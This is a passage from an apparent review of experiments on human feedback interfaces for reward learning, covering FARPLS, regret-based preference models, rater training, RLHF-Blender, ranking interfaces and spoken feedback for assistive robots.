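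The prompts may also have been unusually poor. They appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which could have put people in a good mood. The robots also stopped automatically before they collided, so a participant could reasonably consider any distance "sufficient". A prompt right after a near miss might have produced more informative answers. The result is therefore evidence against asking at arbitrary moments, but a program might still be able to choose good ones.

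If people choose when to give feedback, some may never give any. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their original 48 participants for this reason. The answers people do give may come mostly from moments they found alarming or impressive, which would leave a reward model with few examples of ordinary behaviour. The researchers did not train a robot on either set of answers, so it is unknown whether the stronger link with perceived safety would have made up for having fewer answers.

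## Experiments on what raters are shown and asked

A rater can watch two clips closely and still give a poor answer, because the important moment may be hard to see or the question may be unclear about what counts as better. Several research groups have therefore changed the screen, the wording of the question or the rater's training, while a program still chooses the pairs.

### FARPLS: pointing out details in the clips

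*FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) began by studying how people cope with a plain screen modelled on the 2017 interface. Twelve participants each compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up one of six cans and places it in a bin. They then watched a recording of their own session and explained their choices.

Some participants changed their criteria partway through. One thought the robot must not knock a can over, until he saw that it could still pick up a fallen one. Another missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Participants also struggled to judge whether a path was long or short for this robot, because they did not know the range of lengths. One participant called the work "incredibly tedious".

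FARPLS (short for Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System) tries to help with each of these problems. It measures every trajectory on 11 features that participants had said they cared about, such as collisions, distance from the table edge, speed and smoothness. It then finds each trajectory's most unusual feature, which is the one whose z-score is furthest from zero:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

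Here $x$ is the trajectory's value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset. Suppose the task takes five seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second. A trajectory that takes 7.5 seconds then has a z-score of 2.5. If none of its other features is as far from the average, the rater sees a chart of all the times, with a red line at 7.5 seconds and a blue line for the other trajectory in the pair.

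A z-score measures how unusual a value is, not how much it matters, so if collisions are common in the dataset, FARPLS may chart a robot's slowness but not the fact that it hit two cans. The rater can still find the collisions using a row of buttons under the videos. Each button replays a key moment, such as a collision, the pick-up or the can's highest point. If both videos contain the same kind of moment, both moments play side by side.

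FARPLS also changes the order of the pairs. It clusters the trajectories by dynamic time warping, as Kompatscher and colleagues' chart does, but compares them on safety, efficiency and quality of movement. Raters begin with pairs from clusters they have not yet seen, so they learn the range of behaviour early. FARPLS then prioritises pairs with few labels and ranks the pairs by several measures, including how similar the two trajectories are and how much previous raters disagreed.

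Finally, FARPLS checks whether raters are paying attention by repeating an earlier pair after the first 15 comparisons and then after every ten. It praises raters who give the same answer as before and suggests a break to those who don't.

Lyu and colleagues tested FARPLS with 42 new participants. Half used FARPLS, and half used a plain screen with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeated ones.

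| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | 0.002 |
| Ease of establishing criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.025 |
| Support for finding important features (1 to 7) | 4.10 | 5.76 | 0.0005 |
| Feeling of overlooking details (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 0.89 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.042 |
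| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in the labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |

The gain in consistency, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.64 standard deviations, and the extra time is about 0.97 standard deviations. A randomly chosen FARPLS user would be more consistent than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

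Suppose a rater's answer matches their settled preference with the same probability each time, and the rater does not remember earlier answers. The two answers to a repeated pair agree if both match that preference or neither does, so 79% consistency corresponds to 88% matching answers, and 89% consistency to 94%. FARPLS would then halve the share of answers that don't match, from 12% to 6%. Each answer would carry about 1.44 times as much information but took 1.39 times as long, so by this rough estimate, FARPLS users gave hardly any more information per minute.

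Consistent labels can be wrong. A repeated pair comes with the same chart, so a rater who always follows the chart will be consistent even if the chart emphasises something they care little about. The early repeats may also have been easier in the FARPLS group, whose first pairs came from different clusters. Lyu and colleagues judged the labels only by consistency and time, so their study does not show whether a robot would learn more from them.

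The participants got all the additions at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. They rated the new order of pairs highest, at an average of 6.24 out of 7 for helping them become familiar with the task. The charts and replays scored between 5.6 and 5.9, and the attention messages about 5. If the order of pairs is the most useful part, it could be used with a plain two-video screen without giving raters anything more to read.

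In DxHF, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply a similar approach to written answers, breaking each one into separate claims for the rater to compare. This could help raters spot a false statement in a long answer, much as a replay button helps them find a collision. It could also distract them from qualities of the whole answer, such as its tone or the order of its argument.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

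A rater who notices all the details in a clip still has to decide how to weigh them. If a delivery van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, the rater could reward the coin or penalise the van for driving the wrong way. The partial return model adds up the rewards within a clip, so it counts only the coin.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a preference model based on regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

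$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

The first term is the best total reward available at the start of the clip. The bracket contains the reward collected in the clip plus the best reward still available at its end. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero. The formula for the rater's choice uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in partial return, but is otherwise unchanged. The rater is more likely to choose the clip with lower regret.

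Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a delivery van. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the task. Suppose it starts five moves from the destination. In one clip, it drives three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last one. In the other, it drives three squares towards the destination and finds no coins.

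| | Away, with a coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best reward still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Sum of the two | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 40 = 5 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The partial return model predicts that 73% of answers will favour the clip with the coin, while the regret model predicts that 99% will favour the other clip.

The two models can also disagree when the clips earn the same reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes two clips that both have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4. The partial return model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people will tend to prefer the other clip.

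The revised version of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper adds another preference model, based on the change in expected return:

$$\text{change} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

When outcomes are certain, this is simply regret with the sign reversed. The two separate when luck plays a part, because regret then depends on how good each action was before its outcome was known:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

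Here $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ and then acts as well as possible. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 50, so buying it loses 0.5 on average. The change in expected return is +49 for a winner and −1 for a loser, but both have a regret of 0.5 because they made the same bad decision.

Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that the regret model predicted people's preferences better than partial return did and led to better learned rewards. Partial return remains popular partly because it is simpler to use. With regret, the learner also has to estimate the best possible future under a reward function that is still changing.

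### Making raters fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing the interface so that people's answers would fit a given formula. Knox and colleagues had suggested this as future work in 2022. Researchers usually try to improve the formula instead, so that it describes people better.

Participants first learned the rules of the delivery game and drove the van themselves. In the full game, driving on brick roads loses more points than driving on plain ones, and hitting a sheep loses 50 points and ends the task. Participants then compared drawings of short paths, usually three moves long. In each experiment, the researchers influenced one group towards one of two preference models and a second group towards the other, and did not influence a control group.

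The table gives the share of answers that match the choices of someone who follows the target model perfectly. The group sizes are for the influenced and control groups.

| Change to the interface | Target model | People | Match, control | Match, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
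| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
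| Reworded question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In all four experiments that compared the two models, the control groups, whom nobody had influenced, followed regret more closely than partial return. Part of the gap may come from ties, because many three-move paths earn the same score, but the result still suggests that people naturally consider where a path is heading.

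The researchers also tested how well each target model predicted the answers when it allowed for random errors. The p-values overstate the certainty of these results. The tests treat every answer as a separate observation, but a person who misunderstands a rule will misapply it many times, and after the first experiment each group had only nine or ten people, who judged about 50 pairs each.

### Displaying the numbers

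In the first experiment, the screen showed participants either the score of each path or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers, but both groups' preferences moved towards the preference model based on the number they saw (p < 0.01).

This was only a demonstration that people can be influenced, because if a program could display the true reward, raters would be unnecessary. Agents trained on the influenced answers also reached near-optimal behaviour more often, meaning at least 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best possible. However, the partial return group's lead disappeared with the largest training sets.

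The agents may be better partly because of which pairs people judged. A second round of data collection, with new participants, added pairs in which one path ended early. Such pairs are especially useful to the partial return model. They made up 46% of the comparisons for the group that saw scores, but only 21% for the control group. The sizes of the datasets suggest that the reward models learned from both rounds together. If so, the displayed scores may explain less of the improvement.

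### Training raters

In the second experiment, participants first learned a rule for judging pairs of paths. One group learned to compare the "score so far", which is the partial return. The other learned to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the best reward still available. This score gives the same ranking as regret when both paths start in the same place. Participants calculated these scores for example paths, practised on 18 pairs (with feedback on the last 12), and were told how not to decide. The main session used a map that was not in the practice pairs.

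Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the control group (p < 0.01). Some of the difference probably came from the question, since the trained groups had to say which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

The groups may also have differed in how well they understood the game. The researchers replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended at a sheep. This removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Learning to plan the rest of a route may have taught people the game as well as the rule.

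Training people to follow regret led to near-optimal agents more often, as the researchers had hoped. Surprisingly, when the learning algorithm assumed that preferences follow partial return, preferences from people trained to follow partial return produced worse learned rewards than the control group's did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace this to the choice of pairs. Comparisons of equally long paths don't determine the zero point of the reward. Suppose the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, so a move that should lose 1 point earns 1 instead. Every three-move path then scores 6 points too high, so the mistake can't be detected from the rater's answers. But in the full game, the agent can earn more by driving around forever than by making a delivery.

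Comparing a path that ends early with one that continues helps expose such an error. Only 72 of the 500 pairs offered this comparison, because the researchers had generated the paths from random moves to make the experiment more realistic. They then added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and labelled them using the partial return rule. With these additions, the partial return learner produced near-optimal agents more often from every group's answers, so the shortage of such pairs explains at least part of the problem.

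The partial return learner also did well with answers from people who had learned regret. It did better with these than with answers from people who had learned partial return, even though its formula assumes that raters judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers a likely explanation. A learner that treats regret-based answers as if they were based on partial return learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that maximises this number still chooses well, and it gains nothing by driving in circles.

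### Taking the rule to a new game

A company would usually have to train raters on examples with a known score and then give them a task where the score is unknown. To approximate this, the researchers taught people the same rules in the delivery game, then asked them to judge a spaceship on its way to Earth in a new game. The rewards were different, such as −15 for crossing an asteroid field and +3 for a gold nugget.

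People who had learned partial return also followed it in the new game (p < 0.01), but people who had learned regret followed regret no more closely than the control group did.

The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret takes more effort to calculate and participants also had a second game to learn. The regret group did report more difficulty focusing, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for partial return. They also felt less able to work out the right quantity (4.6 compared with 6.0). But 2.4 is near the easy end, so fatigue may not fully explain the result. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which probably left less room for improvement than with partial return.

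Both kinds of training were followed by better learned rewards in the new game. This is hard to explain for regret, since the answers did not fit the rule any better. The researchers judged this outcome from graphs, not with a statistical test, so the improvement may be due to chance.

### Rewording the question

Changing the question is the easiest of these interventions. The researchers proposed several wordings and voted on which would work best. For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" For partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The control group again said which path they preferred.

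The question about immediate outcomes moved people's answers towards partial return (p < 0.05), although less than training had. The question about decision-making had no clear effect (p = 0.69), and the share of answers that matched regret fell slightly. Agents trained on the answers to either question did somewhat better than the control group's agents.

The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van in the delivery game to a random exit. On average, only some of the tunnels were worth entering. Neither new question significantly shifted people's answers towards the measure it targeted (p = 0.88 for the change in expected return and p = 0.41 for regret). However, the question targeting the change in expected return unintentionally shifted answers significantly towards regret.

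One unplanned result among so many tests is weak evidence of a real effect. It does suggest that designers cannot rely on their own reading of a question to predict how raters will interpret it. The learned rewards improved when raters answered the question about the change in expected return, while the results for the regret question were mixed.

### Telling raters what the robot is unsure about

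A program can also tell raters what to look at and interpret their answers accordingly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this in simulations and a user study. A simulated robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The arm has already learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one requirement, such as keeping away from the person.

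The method has two parts. The first is an informed prior, a starting belief about how much each feature matters. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the teacher handled well, discards what it learned about the neglected one, and assumes that irrelevant objects such as an apple don't matter. Almost all its uncertainty then concerns the neglected feature, so the most informative pairs are clips that differ in that feature.

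The second part is an explanation. Before the comparisons, a message names the feature that the robot is uncertain about and asks the rater to focus on it. The learner also changes its formula for the clip's reward:

$$R = \sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l$$

Here $\phi_l$ is the amount of feature $l$ in the clip, such as distance from the person, and $w_l$ is the weight the robot is learning. $\beta_l$ measures how much attention the rater pays to the feature. After an explanation, the learner sets $\beta_l$ to zero for every feature the explanation did not mention.

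Twelve people tried all four combinations of the two parts. With each combination, they answered ten questions about keeping away from the laptop and ten about keeping away from the person. The informed prior significantly improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001, partial eta squared = 0.92), and so did the explanations (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001, partial eta squared = 0.87). Both effects were very large, since partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after the other factors' effects are removed. The two parts also strengthened each other's effects (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002), presumably because an instruction to focus on one feature helps most when the clips differ in it.

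Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced the perceived workload (p = 0.002). Participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not clearly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features.

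Such reactions matter because the formula assumes that raters consider only the feature they are told to focus on. Suppose the cup stays far from the person but passes over the laptop in one clip, and passes close to the person but avoids the laptop in the other. A rater told to focus on the person may still choose the second clip to protect the laptop. The learner will then treat that choice as evidence that the cup should pass close to people.

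The explanation experiment changed the message and the formula together, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers told the program which feature the teacher had neglected, whereas in practice the robot has to infer this and can be wrong. They measured success against a reward they had written themselves, after explaining its four goals to the participants. A participant who weighed those goals differently would have appeared to make mistakes.

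In simulations where the teacher had neglected one feature, explanations helped during the first few questions, but the learned reward later got worse. The robot had learned that the neglected feature mattered but had no answers about how to weigh it against the other features. Merker and colleagues' method caps the sum of the squared weights at 1. If the correct weights are 0.8 for the person and 0.6 for the laptop, a long series of answers about the person alone can push the person's weight towards 1 and the laptop's towards 0.

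The participants answered ten questions per task, so a longer study might have reached this decline. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the rater's attention as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested this with people.

### Removing noise or steering people

These interfaces could improve labels by helping people express what they already think, but they could also lead people to give answers that fit an algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they do not try to change a person's underlying reward, only how the person turns it into a choice. On this view, a rater who learns to judge by partial return still has the same underlying reward, and the rater's choices are useful to anyone who knows which criterion the rater applied.

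The reply's mathematics is sound. A rater who follows partial return will prefer the van that picks up a coin while driving in the wrong direction. A learner that assumes partial return will correctly conclude that the coin is worth something, and it can learn the value of the destination from other pairs, if such pairs exist. Problems arise when the rater and the learner follow different rules without anyone knowing.

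But training in partial return did more than remove noise. The trained participants' answers fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did, in both the delivery game and the new one. If training had only made people more careful, their answers should have fitted that model at least as well. Participants also had reservations about the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they gave an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

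Regret training seems more like helping people with a judgement they were already trying to make. In the delivery game, it brought participants' answers closer to both models than the control group's were, and participants rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 on average. If the extra computation is feasible, a designer may therefore do better to assume that raters judge by regret than to train them not to.

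It is harder to test whether the interventions left people's underlying reward unchanged, because the researchers gave participants a scoring system to learn rather than using their own rewards, and excluded those who had not understood it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer one related objection, that the interventions merely taught people the scoring system better. If that were so, one group's answers should have fitted every model best, but this did not happen in the experiments where the interventions worked. This result is evidence about how people apply a reward they have memorised, but it does not show what happens to values they hold themselves.

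In ordinary use, people may work out what they want while they are judging, as Lyu and colleagues' first participants did when they changed their minds about fallen cans. Someone whose criteria are still forming has no fixed reward, so a chart that repeatedly highlights slow movements, or a question about immediate outcomes, could affect which criteria they settle on.

An experiment could test this by asking people to teach an agent a behaviour of their own choice. Some would learn a rule or see highlighted features, while others would use a plain screen. Each person would then answer a neutrally worded question comparing agents trained on both kinds of labels, without knowing which was which. If people preferred the agents trained with guidance, the guidance would have helped them express their own goals. If the guided labels fitted the formula better but people liked the resulting agents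 less, the guidance would have steered them towards someone else's goals.

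## Experiments on the form of the answer

In the experiments on display and wording, raters nearly always chose the better of two clips. Other forms of answer include scoring a single clip, ranking several, correcting a mistake, and saying what was wrong. Each form gives the learning algorithm a different amount of information and requires a different amount of effort from the rater.

### RLHF-Blender

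Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, presented a web interface for studying these forms side by side. An experimenter can switch each of its tools on or off:

- a slider for rating one recording
- a drag-and-drop area for putting two or more recordings in order
- a control for correcting the agent, with which the rater selects a moment and suggests a better action
- a version of the same control for demonstrating the task from scratch
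- a brush for marking the parts of an image that matter

The program stores every answer in one format. Each record includes what the answer refers to (a single state, a segment, a whole episode or the entire task), whether it concerns the behaviour itself or a feature of it, what the rater said, and details such as the time and the rater's identity. The program stores a rating as a recording with a score, and a ranking as a list of recordings with their positions. A correction can become an ordinary preference label, with the corrected trajectory preferred to the original.

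The main purpose of these experiments is to find out how reliable each form of answer is. Researchers usually assume a value for β, the measure of a rater's consistency. Metz and colleagues propose estimating it by adding up separate contributions from the form of the answer, the task, the stage of training and other factors. They call this a simplification, and it could fail badly where the factors interact. For example, a rater can easily demonstrate a route through a small grid but may find it impossible to demonstrate a gait by controlling every joint of a robot.

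The system was published before any large user study had been run with it. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six forms of feedback in ten environments, but all the feedback was simulated, and the paper called for studies with people to determine realistic error levels. Descriptions, which in this simulation gave the exact average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions, generally produced the best results. People would struggle to provide this number, as Zhang and colleagues found with CLRVis. The simulation therefore shows that such descriptions would be useful if people could provide them, but not that raters should switch to them.

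Ratings from real people follow the true return less closely than simulated ratings do. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated single trajectories and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. Some of this variation may be inconsistency, but some may come from qualities that the true reward doesn't measure. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

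### Six ways to judge summaries and photographs

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on the form of the answer. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, they asked 360 people to judge either summaries of news articles or colour adjustments to photographs. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026, with a note that its argument now also matters for RLHF. The experiment did not involve agent behaviour, so applying its results to trajectories is an inference.

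Each person used one of six interfaces, with 30 people per interface for each task:

| Interface | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Single rating | Rates one option with a slider |
| Pair | Chooses the better of two options or declares a tie |
| Several ratings | Rates each option in a list with its own slider |
| Strict ranking | Puts a list in order without ties |
| Ranking with ties | Puts a list in order and can give options the same position |
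| Ranking with distances | Places each option on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties and gaps allowed |

All six also had an "I don't know" option. The lists apparently contained four items, since the estimated time per round is about four times the time per item.

Participants worked on three articles or three photographs. For the first four rounds, the program tried settings spread over the whole range, such as different summary lengths or levels of brightness. From the fifth round, it used the person's answers to choose more promising settings, and the person could stop once satisfied. The program ended the task after 20 rounds.

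The researchers collected data from 635 people and kept 360. They excluded, among others, people who gave inconsistent personal details and people who spent too little time on a round (three seconds or less for summaries, one second or less for photographs). This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it could also affect comparisons of speed.

### Time per round and per item

The paper reports test results instead of average times. However, the coefficients of its statistical model imply approximate times for a typical participant, assuming that the researchers measured time in seconds:

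| | Pair | Ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, time per round | 40 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Summaries, time per item | 19 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Photographs, time per round | 7 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Photographs, time per item | 3.4 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

People took about as long per summary in either interface, probably because they spent most of the time reading. They were significantly faster per photograph when they compared pairs (p < 0.001). A photograph takes only a moment to see, so a larger share of the time goes into deciding where it belongs in the list. The difference for photographs is in Ou and colleagues' table, although they write that pairs brought no speed advantage.

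Single ratings did worst. People took significantly longer per item than with pairs and went through more rounds before they stopped. One likely reason is that a person rating a single summary has to remember what earlier summaries were like and what a score of 70 meant at the time.

People using the other interfaces needed a similar number of rounds, about seven for an article and nine for a photograph. By a rough calculation, a typical person therefore spent four and a half minutes on an article with pairs and seven and a half with ranking and distances. A photograph took about one minute with pairs and three with ranking and distances. Longer lists gave the program more comparisons in each round, but people did not finish in fewer rounds.

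The program may be part of the reason. The researchers adapted a method designed for pairs to handle lists, and they acknowledge that a method designed for lists might make better use of them. The extra information in a ranking saves no time if the program cannot use it.

### Ties and "I don't know"

A tie and "I don't know" are different answers, and the 2017 system used only ties as labels. An interface that offers only one of these options cannot record the difference.

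When people had to rank summaries strictly, a typical participant answered "I don't know" about once per article, compared with about once every six articles when the interface also allowed ties. People apparently used "I don't know" to avoid inventing an order for summaries they considered equally good. For photographs, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

Ou and colleagues also found that people declared the most ties when ranking with distances. But a list of four contains six pairs, so people have more opportunities to declare a tie. The model's estimates allow a fairer comparison:

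| Interface | Share of pairs tied, summaries | Share of pairs tied, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 25% | 6% |
| Ranking with ties | 7% | 5% |
| Ranking with distances | 17% | 17% |

These rough figures suggest that longer lists do not in themselves make people more willing to declare ties. For summaries, the share of ties was highest with pairs. The scale in the last interface may also produce ties, because a person can rate two options "good" while slightly preferring one. Recording them as equal would discard that preference.

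The study discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers, so it does not show whether ties improved what the program learned. Lee and colleagues' simulations of raters who declare ties or skip pairs remain more direct evidence for offering these options.

Some studies of robot behaviour discourage ties. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of trajectory segments. They could press the space bar to mark a pair as equal, but were told to avoid this. The screen showed each segment's total reward to help with unclear pairs. The paper argues that volunteers did not simply copy the reward, because most preferred the segment with the lower total in comparisons like one it illustrates. Even so, whenever a volunteer used the totals to break a tie, the label came from the same reward function that the reward model was supposed to learn without seeing.

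### Satisfaction and the hypotheses

After each task, people rated their satisfaction with the result and the process on a scale from 0 to 100. For summaries, the paper's text gives an average of 64 for pairs and 74 for ranking with ties, but the estimates in its tables imply about 69 and 59, which reverses the conclusion. For photographs, the tables imply 58 for pairs and 64 for ranking with ties.

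If the tables are right, people were more satisfied with pairs when they had to read and with lists when they could see every option at a glance. That is plausible, since comparing four summaries means remembering or rereading several paragraphs. The researchers released their data and analysis scripts, so someone could check which figures are correct.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between ranking with distances and comparing pairs in either task. For photographs, people felt they had given clearer feedback when ranking with distances (about 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for pairs). They also found "I don't know" less useful, perhaps because the scale already let them express most of what they thought.

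The researchers had expected each more expressive interface to do better than the simpler ones:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs are better than single ratings | Supported: less time per item and fewer rounds |
| Several ratings are better than one | Partly supported: less time per item and fewer rounds, but no clear gain in results |
| Ranking with ties is better than pairs | Not supported overall: longer rounds and no clear gain in results |
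| Ranking with ties is better than several ratings | Not supported |
| Ranking with ties is better than strict ranking | Mostly not supported: fewer "I don't know" answers, but otherwise similar |
| Ranking with distances is better than pairs and the other lists | Partly supported: more ties and some better results, but no saving in time |

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances when a program can ask only a few questions, and comparing pairs when people need to answer quickly. They base the first recommendation partly on "learned utility", the program's estimate of how much a person liked the results. They write that ranking with distances scored highest on this measure for both photographs and summaries, but in their table, comparing pairs scored higher for summaries. The first recommendation is therefore better supported for photographs than for text.

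### Ranking three robot movements

Ranking robot movements poses a further problem because people cannot watch several physical movements at once. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness or anger. Each handover lasted nine seconds and each gesture lasted five. In every round, participants watched three movements and ranked them from worst to best by dragging boxes into order.

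The researchers limited each list to three movements because working memory is limited. In a pilot study, people also wanted to refer to movements from earlier rounds, so the researchers added a "Favorite" box, where a participant could keep one movement and replace it if a better one appeared. A button played the movement that the program currently predicted the participant would like best.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing the movements, all using the same ranking screen, so it provides no evidence on whether ranking three movements is better than comparing two.

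Information gain selects movements that differ clearly but that the program predicts the person will like about equally. Comparing them is informative, but the movements do not necessarily improve as the program learns. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, draws new movements from near those the person ranked highly. These movements tend to improve but can look too similar to rank. The researchers' own method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates in the same way, sorts them into three clusters, and shows the movement at the centre of each.

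| Average score | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Overall preference (0 to 2) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Participants found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.016), which suggests that clear differences between the movements make ranking easier. They did not find it significantly easier to use than information gain, but they strongly preferred it overall. They seem to have wanted to see the robot improve while they taught it.

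Their preference does not show that they gave better labels. The researchers could not measure each person's true preference, so they tested accuracy with simulated users. When the program described movements by only four or eight numbers, information gain learned the simulated preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG. The study with people used four numbers for handovers and six for gestures. In more realistic robot simulations, also with four numbers, the methods were closer in accuracy. A more pleasant way to answer may still produce better data over a long session if it keeps people attentive, but this study did not test that.

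### Speaking instead of choosing

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not why. If one robot moves more slowly and keeps further away, the rater's choice does not show whether speed or distance mattered. A comment such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" gives a reason and indicates that the robot should slow down.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, compared three ways of collecting preferences from ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects for a meal, then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them, and how often it should notify them. Each person used all three methods, in a varied order: a questionnaire with fixed levels for each setting, pairwise comparisons, and free comments in speech or text.

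The questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and the comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing every pair would have required 153 questions, but the researchers stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants had completed about 41 by then. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

Participants also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard measure of workload that covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Comments scored better than pairs on every scale. Compared with the questionnaire, comments had lower mental and physical demand and better perceived performance, but slightly higher effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the higher effort and frustration to one person who was exhausted after just finishing the pairs.

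The researchers put pairwise comparisons at a disadvantage by asking about every combination, whereas most systems for learning rewards choose a small number of useful pairs. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active learning would be too demanding for these users, but they did not test it. The questionnaire was also the fastest method, so there may be little need for comments or comparisons with three known settings.

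A robot can't use comments until they have been interpreted, so in this system a language model identified the person's needs and wrote rules for the robot, and a second model checked their structure. Three occupational therapists generally judged the rules safe and faithful to what participants had said, and participants mostly approved of them too. The lower workload is good evidence that people found it easier to give feedback, but the researchers did not compare the resulting robot behaviour with that from the other methods, so the study does not show that the feedback produced a better robot.

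Feedback in words also did better in *PrioriTouch* (2025), a smaller study of robots that touch people. Eleven people without mobility limitations gave feedback to a robot whose arm rested against their arm or abdomen. Descriptive feedback caused significantly less workload than controls for setting a magnitude, and ten of the 11 preferred it. The paper describes this as a trade-off between ease and precision. A description can quickly identify what needs to change, but a comparison or number may still be needed to determine by how much.

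### Information per answer and per minute

A longer list always allows a more informative answer. The number of possible orders rises quickly with the number of clips, and the maximum information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number. The following figures assume that the rater watches each clip once and ranks them without ties:

| Clips in the list | Possible orders | Maximum bits per answer | Maximum bits per clip watched |
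|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 | 1.91 |

These are upper limits, because real raters make mistakes and some orders are predictable. They also depend on the rater remembering the clips. If a rater forgets them and has to rewatch them two at a time, each comparison gives at most one bit for two viewings, which is no better than comparing pairs. A box for a favourite clip, or a screen that keeps all the clips visible, can therefore save time as well as make the task easier.

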